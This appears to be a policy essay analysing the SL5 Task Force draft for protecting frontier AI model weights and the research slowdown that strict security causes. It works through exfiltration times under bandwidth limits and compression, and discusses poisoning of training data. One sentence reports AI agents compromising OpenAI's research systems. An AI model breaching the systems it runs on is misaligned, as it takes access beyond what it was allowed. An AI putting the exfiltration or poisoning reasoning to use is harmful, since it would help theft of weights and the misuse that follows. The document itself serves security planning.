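*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL4 adds most routine operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much less about what the strongest attackers could do than about what weaker ones could, so the requirements for SL5 are the least certain.

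Most labs are probably well below SL5. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, though they may have improved since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

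Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, which published its draft in March 2026. Reiner also runs the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the task force. The task force thanks the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, though this does not imply that they endorse the draft.

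Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers know techniques years ahead of public research and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. They may recruit employees, tamper with equipment on its way to the lab, break into buildings, or poison a model's training data.

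The draft's aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask labs to adopt SL5 now. The task force has also given shorter targets of three to six months, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and one to three months, in the institute's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. Even the longest target assumes that the lab has already prepared its buildings, chips and staff, so the first version of the draft concentrates on what a lab must plan years ahead.

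### From the internet to a weight enclave

Outside data first enters a staging area, which is physically separate from the lab's internal systems. If it passes screening, staff can move it to the SL5 network, where researchers write code and run most of their experiments.

The SL5 network has no outside connection, but it can link several sites, including data centers and ordinary city offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Every room with access to the network must follow construction rules based on those for SCIFs. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are banned in these rooms, so a researcher working in one in San Francisco could share files with a colleague at the data center but could not video-call them.

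The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, which hold the models the lab has decided to protect. Anything that needs direct access to those models' weights happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying how a model works internally. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. An enclave's chips run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave each second.

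The division between the SL5 network and the enclaves is meant to preserve much of the iteration loop. In the earlier example, a researcher wants to reorder the training data. A protected model inside an enclave writes the code and sends it out as text. The code runs on the wider SL5 network, without full human review, in a confined machine with few permissions. It trains a small model that isn't valuable enough to need an enclave. The researcher reads the result and tries again. Engineers test and sign the code for use on a protected model only if the idea works.

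Once the necessary packages and data are inside, the air gap may add very little to that researcher's loop time. This is a large advantage over putting the whole lab under the strictest rules.

The design makes selling access to a model less convenient, because customers cannot reach the SL5 network and a lab would have to serve them with models it kept elsewhere. The draft is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, whose best models might be worth more for internal work than for sale. A lab that still depended on selling access to its best model would either lose much of its income or have to keep a copy outside the protected network, where it would be easier to steal.

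### Research that the signing rule slows

The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher cannot type a few lines, see the result and immediately type a few more. Every new piece of code must pass testing and be signed before it runs. The draft does not estimate how long this takes.

The ban probably slows interpretability research most. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and each result often suggests the next question. Twenty ten-minute analyses would normally take 3.3 hours in total. If each one needs new code that takes two hours to approve, the same work takes 43 hours.

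Approved tools with adjustable settings could avoid most of this delay. If the researcher can do 18 of the 20 analyses by changing settings and needs new code for only two, the total falls to 7.3 hours. But a flexible tool is more useful to an attacker, who might combine permitted operations to copy secrets out. The draft requires labs to prevent such combinations, either by checking the order of operations or by approving larger blocks of code that leave less room for misuse. Both approaches restrict what a researcher can do without a new approval.

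Researchers could also develop their methods on less valuable models outside the enclave. This would work well for phenomena that appear in models of every size, but researchers would still need the enclave to study an ability that only the largest model has.

Engineers debugging a large training run would have a similar problem. They can restart a crashed run with code that is already signed, but finding the cause often means adding new measurements, which need approval. If a 100,000-chip cluster costs $2 per chip per hour and sits idle during a two-hour approval, the delay costs $400,000. Engineers could reduce this cost by preparing and signing a large set of diagnostic tools before the run starts, but they would still diagnose new faults more slowly than engineers on an open cluster.

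The ban would barely slow a pretraining run that is going well, because the same code runs for weeks. Fine-tuning with standard methods should also be fairly quick, since researchers can change the examples more often than the code. Work on new training methods would be slower once it needed a protected model.

### The limit on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data is supposed to work even if every other defense fails. A one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters is eight trillion bits, so at one megabit (a million bits) per second it would take about 93 days to leave the enclave. The draft leaves each lab to choose its own limit.

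A lower limit gives the lab more time to notice a theft but restricts how much the protected model can write for people and programs outside. The table assumes that each coding agent continuously writes 50 text fragments a second, at four bytes per fragment.

| Limit per second | Time for the trillion-parameter model to leave | Coding agents the link can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits | 2.5 years | 62 |
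| 1 megabit | 93 days | 625 |
| 10 megabits | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 62,500 |

At one megabit per second, each researcher on a team of 300 could run only about two agents. This limit might slow their work more than the signing rule would, because AI now writes most of the code at leading labs.

The draft suggests several ways to send less data over the link. One is to remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the same link can serve 6,250 agents, or about 21 per researcher. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside the enclave write the code, though the code might be worse. Results that are large but easy to summarize, such as measurements from inside a model, can stay in the enclave.

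The 93 days is an upper estimate, because an attacker could compress the weights before sending them. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut the theft to about 23 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this risk but still counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses. A thief would also have to share the link with ordinary traffic. If the stolen data had to stay within a tenth of the link's capacity to avoid notice, even the compressed model would take about 230 days.

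Labs can combine the limit with checks on what the model sends. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme intended to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. If such checks worked reliably, a lab could allow more outgoing data without making theft much easier.

The limit does little to protect smaller secrets. At one megabit per second, someone could copy out a 20-billion-parameter model in less than two days, and a few lines of code describing a new training method almost instantly. The draft relies on the outer air gap, secure rooms and staff vetting to protect research ideas.

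### Training across several sites

Large training runs normally exchange data among all their chips at every step. If two enclaves each held a copy of a trillion-parameter model, each might need to send about two terabytes of corrections every few seconds. At one megabit per second, a single exchange would take half a year. The draft therefore requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may make training across sites infeasible.

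One speculative proposal is to run reinforcement learning at several sites and exchange updates by disk once a day. Copying the data is easy because two terabytes fits on a single drive. The harder problem is that each site must train for a day without the others' updates.

Research on low-communication training shows that sites can work separately for at least a short time. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of a model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups and an exchange every 500 steps, DiLoCo performed about as well as ordinary training. The models in those tests had at most 400 million parameters, but the startup Prime Intellect later used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents.

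If each training step takes six seconds, the 500 steps between exchanges in the DiLoCo test would take 50 minutes. With a daily exchange, the copies would train separately for 14,400 steps, about 29 times as long. They would probably diverge too much for simple averaging to work well, so daily exchange looks unpromising for pretraining a single frontier model. An hourly exchange between enclaves a few minutes' drive apart would be much closer to the tested conditions.

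Daily exchange is more plausible for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which a site can do with slightly old weights. If the weights change every ten minutes, though, a site that receives new ones once a day will end up 144 updates behind. Training methods can tolerate some delay, but a lab would have to test whether they could tolerate this much. Each site could instead train the model on different skills, such as programming and mathematics, and the lab could try to combine the results afterward.

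Carrying the disks adds delay and risk. If packing, checking and transporting them takes six hours and the chips wait, a 24-hour round of training stretches to 30 hours and the lab loses a fifth of its computing time. The sites could keep training during the journey, but the updates would be older when they arrived. If three sites each sent a disk to the other two every day, couriers would carry about 2,200 disks a year. An attacker who stole and decrypted one might get most of the model without using the slow network link.

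A lab with one very large site might avoid the problem. A one-gigawatt site could run at least 500,000 Blackwell-class chips, about 30 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. The lab could pretrain its main model there and use other sites for independent experiments. The draft does not settle whether an enclave must fit in one building or can span a campus. The answer could affect training speed more than the choice of disks does, because few buildings have anywhere near a gigawatt of power.

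Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made secure enough to replace the disks. Such connections would help only if the lab also let much more data leave each enclave, which would make the weights easier to steal.

### Screening all outside data

Foreign agents could publish a web page or piece of code designed to make a model trained on it behave badly. The draft requires labs to screen everything a model might read, including images, video, test questions and configuration files, for such attacks. Suspicious items stay in quarantine until the lab decides what to do with them.

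Reviewing flagged pretraining data could be a large job. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion text fragments, which would be 15 billion documents if each had 1,000 fragments. If software flagged one document in 10,000, people would have 1.5 million to review. At a minute each, that would take 25,000 hours, or three months for a team of 50. The draft allows a lab to review only a sample, and a 1% sample would take 250 hours. The lab could discard the other flagged documents with little effect on training.

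Most of this work can happen before a training run, so it adds to set-up time rather than loop time. A false alarm is more disruptive when a researcher needs one particular package or dataset that afternoon. The lab would have to copy and screen any websites or programs used by each new reinforcement learning task, and tasks that rely on the live internet could not run inside.

Screening may take this time and still not stop the best attackers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot reliably detect sophisticated attacks, and list this among the draft's main open questions. They ask labs to invest in better detectors and to record which detector version checked each item, so that staff can rescan old data when detection improves. A lab might find during a rescan that it had already trained a model on something harmful.

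### Private vetting and the two-person rule

The draft replaces government clearances with five private sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a form modeled on the government's, and the lab checks it against sources that a private company can lawfully use. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and with people who know them. The top level covers those with the closest access to the weights and restricts what they can do after leaving the lab. Screening repeats every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

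This should let a lab keep more of its researchers, because a private system need not exclude the 120 noncitizens in the earlier example of a 300-person team. Just Security notes that companies in other industries have managed foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology for decades, and argues that AI labs could adapt their methods. The draft does not yet settle how to screen noncitizens to an equivalent standard, or how far labs can monitor employees under the privacy laws of California, where several leading labs are based.

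Private vetting is also less reliable, since a company cannot search intelligence files for signs that an applicant is a foreign agent. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's revision of one of the draft's rules, says government vetting would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Government vetting would also bring back some of the waits that private vetting was meant to avoid.

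The rules on entering rooms could be a greater obstacle to daily work. Only people with the top private clearance may enter a secure area without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. Since people can access the SL5 network only from secure areas, these rules seem to apply to researchers' offices as well as the data center. If 60 members of a 300-person team had the top clearance and each could escort five colleagues, 48 of them would have to spend their days escorting the other 240.

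A lab could clear nearly everyone at the top level, but that would give many more people the access that the levels are meant to limit. The revised rule refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves rather than to all secure areas. If the task force applies that narrower wording throughout the standard, ordinary researchers may not need escorts in their offices.

Two people must also approve sensitive operations, such as copying protected weights, and one of them must have the top clearance. The wait for approval is short during the day but could be long at night. Keeping two such people at a site around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The draft still requires two people because private vetting might miss a spy.

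### Buildings and chips that take years

A lab has to prepare most of its buildings before it decides to switch. An ordinary SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months, and the draft adds requirements such as entry chambers with interlocking doors. Enclave servers also need racks shielded to block their electrical signals. The lab's own security chief or site manager can approve the finished rooms, so the lab doesn't have to wait for a government official. But Thiergart and colleagues question whether a lab's approval of its own building would provide meaningful assurance.

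Chips could take longer, because designers have to add the required security features before manufacturing begins, and those features can take years to develop. The draft calls for AI chips that keep their memory private even from the computer they are attached to, encrypt everything they send to other chips, and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but their memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial security designs generally do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

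A lab that wants to use SL5 in 2028 therefore has to negotiate with chip makers now, without knowing whether it will ever need the features. Software restrictions could replace some of these features, but would be harder to build and might make research less flexible. If suitable chips arrived late, the lab would have to wait, use older or less convenient hardware, or accept weaker security.

Preparation may cause little delay if the lab includes these features in sites it was going to build anyway. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that creating the option to switch does not in itself slow AI progress, because the lab can work normally until it switches. Nevo also proposes small government-backed sites that would run models but not pretrain them. These sites could be used to test the security measures and to house a finished model in an emergency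 if it turned out to need protection.

### Arguments over the cost

Nevo says full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a large sum even for a leading lab, though Anthropic already spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. A lab that paid for this security while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage. A lab would also bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole its model, so it might spend less on security than would be best for the country. Nevo therefore wants the government to help pay for the facilities.

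Money may be easier to find than staff willing to accept the restrictions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights because they exist in people's heads and conversations as well as on computers. Its highest level of protection includes a ban on remote work with sensitive ideas, limits on travel, and possibly housing at the site. Researchers would be assigned to separate compartments, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive ones.

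The experts consulted for that study generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify the disruption such measures would cause. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned costly protections against eavesdropping that people from the intelligence agencies mostly considered essential.

Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that extreme compartmentalization would make labs too unproductive, that government clearances were too slow, and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centers. The draft responds by letting engineers work from secure city offices and share a large research network, with the strictest controls only around the weights.

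Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, consider compartments the main way to protect ideas, because they limit how much any one employee can reveal. A spy on the SL5 draft's research network might be unable to steal a model but could still memorize the method used to train it. A lab could also add compartments to the research network, but researchers would then find it harder to learn from each other's experiments. A lab following the draft can therefore work faster if it mainly wants to protect its finished models than if it also needs to keep its methods secret.

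## Could a government-run frontier project keep pace? Proposals and an estimate

A lab that followed the SL5 draft would still be a private company, but other proposals would have the government build secure facilities for frontier AI or run the development itself. Whether those proposals make sense depends partly on how much they would slow the work, which few people have tried to estimate.

### What the White House has ordered

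The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include high-security AI computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI. Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to produce it. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, but Trump did not require officials to publish one, and parts of it may be classified.

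The order does not commit the government to training frontier models. The new facilities could run models that companies trained elsewhere, and Congress would have to pay for them. Trump wants agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and to develop their own AI when commercial products don't suit their security needs or missions. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, describes the government as a large customer for a technology it cannot replicate.

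Other parts of the memorandum could help a secure project start faster. It directs agencies to help willing companies vet staff and protect data centers, to use special pay to hire AI specialists, and to set up a reserve of outside experts. But one provision could slow a project down. It requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to prevent a supplier from disabling a system, but it also prevents the supplier from installing a better version on its own schedule.

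The memorandum also gives a role to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The mission's founding order calls for a shared platform of supercomputers, data and models. The platform must meet rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and the department must vet outside users. Trump gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem. The order does not, however, set up a frontier lab.

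In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* called for protecting sensitive research without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". It is hard to judge what counts as "unduly" without an estimate of how much security delays research.

### Two proposals for moving frontier work into secure facilities

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government could back a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at every task. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months. They think labs cannot add strong security to existing data centers, so the project would need a new one. They warn that the country might have to begin construction within months on a secure site of about a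 gigawatt.

Harris and Harris worry about speed as well as theft. Replacing Chinese-made data center components would take years, and some other security measures need months or years of research. A project that waited for all of this might lose to China, so they would accept some compromises on components. They also report that many researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would make a project safer from some kinds of spying, but the project would lose people it could not easily replace. The executive summary doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow research.

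Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted air-gapped data centers for both training and running models, and he wanted every researcher to work in a SCIF. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and labs would strictly limit outside software. He thought only the government could protect labs this well, because private companies cannot investigate their employees thoroughly enough or threaten them with prison for leaking.

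Aschenbrenner argues that the country can tolerate a 10% slowdown even if a lab competing with other American labs may not be able to, because keeping 90% of the research pace as a national advantage is better than moving at full speed while a rival steals everything. He also argues for starting early, because imposing the same security measures suddenly in an emergency would slow research much more.

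### Published estimates of the slowdown

Aschenbrenner's 10% is the clearest published number, but it is an illustration. The essay doesn't derive it from the measures on the list, some of which look likely to slow work by more than 10%. A 10% slowdown allows only about 53 minutes of extra waiting for every eight hours of work, and one slow approval a day would use that up.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, predicts that protection against the strongest states would slow research "a lot", but doesn't estimate by how much. Researchers would wait for approvals, could not export large results, and would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They might also lose much of the help they get from the newest models. Safety research could slow the most because much of it involves testing the most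 capable model in many different ways. The author still thinks the protection is worth the delay.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. In its scenario, a leading American company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research during 2027. The government gives OpenBrain's staff two months to get clearances, and most receive them in time, although in reality contractors now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. Some staff, including some foreigners, lose their access, but the loss is "only somewhat costly" because AI does so much of the work. A month later, removing every human researcher would slow progress by 50%, so losing a minority of them would presumably slow it much less.

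That reasoning depends on more automation than the labs have reported. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, so losing experienced people would still hurt.

After China steals a model, OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections but keeps the fast links between its training data centers. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that throttling these links "would impede progress too much". The SL5 draft would cut them and send the data by encrypted disk.

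In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to bring a lab's protection of its weights from SL3 to SL5. The estimate is based partly on a poll of ten people at a security workshop, who gave about a 33% chance that the government would respond to a major theft by reaching SL5 within six months. In an earlier poll, 15 of 27 participants disagreed that six months would be enough for an entire frontier effort, even with a budget above $100 billion, and six agreed. Both groups were small and made up of people who attend AI security workshops, so the results are informed guesses.

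Dean also publishes a table of "slowdown" percentages, which reach 40% for the Chinese project by December 2027. These are forecasts of how much each country could slow the other by sabotage, not of how much security measures slow a project's own work. Security may therefore have a benefit that the other estimates leave out, because a lab that prevents sabotage could work faster overall despite the extra checks.

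OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is the closest thing to a measurement. In the week after the company tightened security around its Astra model, Astra-class work lost chips, but work on other models took up most of them. The net fall in chip use was about 9% of what Astra-class work had been using. This looks close to Aschenbrenner's figure, but it measures one week of chip use, not research progress, and it depended on OpenAI having less restricted work to switch to.

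### A simple model of friction

Suppose security makes a fraction *f* of research time take *k* times as long and leaves the rest unchanged. The research then takes (1 − *f*) + *f* × *k* times as long overall. If a fifth of the time is affected and that part takes three times as long, the whole takes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times as long.

| Share of work affected (*f*) | Twice as long (*k* = 2) | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
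|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The extra time is *f* × (*k* − 1), so a long delay that affects little work can add as much time as a short one that affects a lot. A lab can respond by making the affected steps faster or by moving work away from them.

The delays at real and proposed facilities suggest values for *f* and *k*. If one turn of the loop in ten has to wait for imported software (*f* = 0.1), each transfer takes three days, and the team tests its bundles first, *k* is about 4.3 and the total is 1.3. With a link as fast as Livermore's, the total is barely above 1. An interpretability researcher under the SL5 draft, who needs newly approved code for two analyses in 20, also has an *f* of 0.1. But if each of those two analyses takes two hours and ten minutes instead of ten minutes, *k* is 13 and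 the total is 2.2.

Few people at a lab do that kind of work all day. If a fifth of the lab's research takes 2.2 times as long and the rest takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long, the lab's research as a whole would take 1.24 to 1.48 times as long, making it 19% to 32% slower. The weights are a guess, but only fairly favorable ones would reduce the slowdown to 10%.

The formula overstates the delay when researchers can do other useful work while they wait. It understates the delay if security also makes the research worse, for example because people cannot get a clearance or never hear about another team's result.

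The estimate also leaves out the number of chips. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers computing power for experiments a main source of better algorithms, and perhaps the largest. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, approvals and imports affect a smaller share of the total time. But in that case, a government project with half a private lab's chips would be well behind even if its security caused no delays.

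A government could also have more chips than any one company. In *AI 2027*, officials consider using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centers. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Having two and a half times as many chips could make up for a lot of lost engineering speed, although each added data center would be a weak point until it was secured.

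### Set-up time against daily friction

A project may also lose time during set-up, while it builds and moves. The table shows how many months of progress a project would lose to each cause alone. The first two columns assume that all research stops during set-up.

| Period | 6-month set-up | 12-month set-up | Work takes 1.1 times as long | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 | 12 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
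| Two years | 6 | 12 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Four years | 6 | 12 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 21.3 |

Over one year, set-up delays a project more than friction does in every case, but over four years friction delays it more unless the friction is very mild. If friction makes work take 1.4 times as long, the time lost to it exceeds a six-month set-up after 21 months and a 12-month set-up after three and a half years. A project with both a six-month set-up and friction of 1.4 would make about 13 months of progress in its first two years.

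Planners should therefore prioritize preparation if they expect the decisive period to be short, and daily working conditions if they expect a long competition. In a short competition, the worst choice would be to wait for an emergency and then stop work for a year to move.

An existing lab can keep working during the set-up and lose only the time spent on the move. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to a lab's chief of information security, gives examples of early steps. A lab could install the extra network cables without using them. It could record, with employees' consent, which websites they need, then find replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also ask engineers to try a secure way of using model weights, and let them switch back while the security team fixed whatever annoyed them.

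A new government project has no existing lab, so it would do no research during the whole set-up period unless it took over a company or hired one to do the work.

These figures also help check Aschenbrenner's comparison between 90% speed and losing everything. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead, roughly the lead in Dean's forecast, and its Chinese rival advances as fast as the American lab would without the security. At 90% speed, the American lead would last five years. If the work takes 1.4 times as long, it would last 21 months. If research stops for a year during the move, the rival would catch up after six months.

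Aschenbrenner's argument still holds if theft would otherwise erase the lead at once, because a 21-month lead is better than none. The argument is weaker if thieves get only part of what they want, or if they can steal research ideas even from the secure site. Aschenbrenner expected those ideas to be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

### Whether better AI makes isolation more expensive

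Some people expect air gaps to become a greater disadvantage as AI tools improve. Engineers on an open network can start using a new coding product the day it comes out, while a lab behind an air gap has to arrange a separate installation of each product. People in air-gapped military units have written software for decades, but they gave up less when the main tool they lacked was a search engine.

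Others expect a lab to lose very little speed if it can run its own models inside the air gap. AI already does most of the lab's coding, and it could rebuild any tools the lab cannot bring in.

The disagreement is over whether AI shortens the waits as much as it shortens the work. Suppose a piece of research takes one month on an open network and 1.4 months at a secure site, because of 0.4 months of waiting, and AI then makes the work itself three times as fast.

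| Situation | Open lab, in months | Secure site, in months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| AI triples the speed of work, and waits stay the same | 0.33 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| The secure site has older AI that speeds up work only 1.5 times | 0.33 | 1.07 | 3.2 |
| Both have the best AI, and it also removes three-quarters of the waiting | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.3 |

In every row, the secure site is faster with good AI than it used to be. But it can fall much further behind an open lab, especially if its AI is out of date.

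Recent software projects suggest that AI can remove many of the waits for missing tools. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

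At Bun's rate, an agent could rewrite a 10,000-line library in about five hours. Rewriting it would be much faster than a three-day import and wouldn't require approval to bring in outside code.

Both teams had the great advantage of a working program to copy, though. They could read its code and check the new version against the old one. A lab could do the same with open-source software once it had the source code inside. But if the maker of a commercial product kept the code secret, the lab would have to design a replacement from a description.

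Homemade tools can also be less secure. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a new internal tool has had hardly any users to find its flaws, unlike popular public software. The author expects AI to help find these flaws but not to make up the difference for at least a couple of years. An air gap reduces the danger because fewer attackers can reach the tool, but an employee working for a foreign state still could.

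AI helps much less with delays caused by people checking its work. OpenAI restricted its research systems in 2026 after agents compromised them, so more capable agents may bring more checks. An agent could prepare the evidence for an official in minutes, but the official might still take a week to read it. The SL5 draft partly avoids this problem by letting AI-written code run on the wider research network without full human review. Thiergart and colleagues call for "productivity-optimised" security standards, and the rule on AI-written code probably does more for productivity than any other in the draft.

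The optimists are therefore mostly right about missing software, and the pessimists are right about approvals. Their disagreement matters less for a company than for a government, because a frontier lab behind an air gap already has its best model, including unreleased versions. A government project would need a company to supply its best model and keep replacing it. The fastest recorded deliveries to classified clouds took 35 to 54 days, and the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, a leading maker of coding models, from its networks. Without current models, the project would be in the third row of the table, where the work takes 3.2 times as long.

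### What secrecy cost the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a national AI effort often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its director, General Leslie Groves, divided the work among separate sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee for enriching uranium, Hanford in Washington State for making plutonium, and Los Alamos for designing the bombs. Most workers knew only what they needed for their own jobs.

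Los Alamos was an exception. Robert Oppenheimer, its scientific director, held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different teams discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves disliked the risk but allowed it. Guards, fences and censored mail cut the laboratory off from the outside world, but its scientists could talk to each other fairly freely.

In the lecture *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed the laboratory's calculations. The young soldiers who operated the calculating machines did not know what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began to improve the methods and work nights without supervision. They then finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They had also become more experienced by then, so learning the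 purpose of the work cannot account for all of the difference.

Feynman also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were handling enriched uranium without knowing how an accidental chain reaction could start. The Army had kept that information from them, and Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the danger.

The participants disagreed about the overall effect. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who first urged the government to study the bomb, complained that the divisions between groups slowed the work. Groves argued in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that the divisions made the work more efficient because people concentrated on their own tasks. There was no second project without secrecy for comparison. Los Alamos went from opening to the first nuclear test in a little over two years, but it had an enormous budget and could recruit many of the world's best physicists.

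For AI, the comparison suggests that isolating the whole project from the outside may slow research less than restricting what researchers inside it can share with each other. Aschenbrenner's plan includes both. The simple model leaves out the effect of internal restrictions, because a researcher who never hears about a useful result doesn't spend any time waiting for it.

Open discussion also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Dean uses the Manhattan Project to estimate how many spies a modern AI lab has, and assumes that about 0.5% of the people with access to the lab's most important ideas are leaking them. At that rate, a 300-person team would have one or two. The ten people in the workshop poll gave, on average, a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least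 one spy or coerced employee, even if the project had tried to keep them out.
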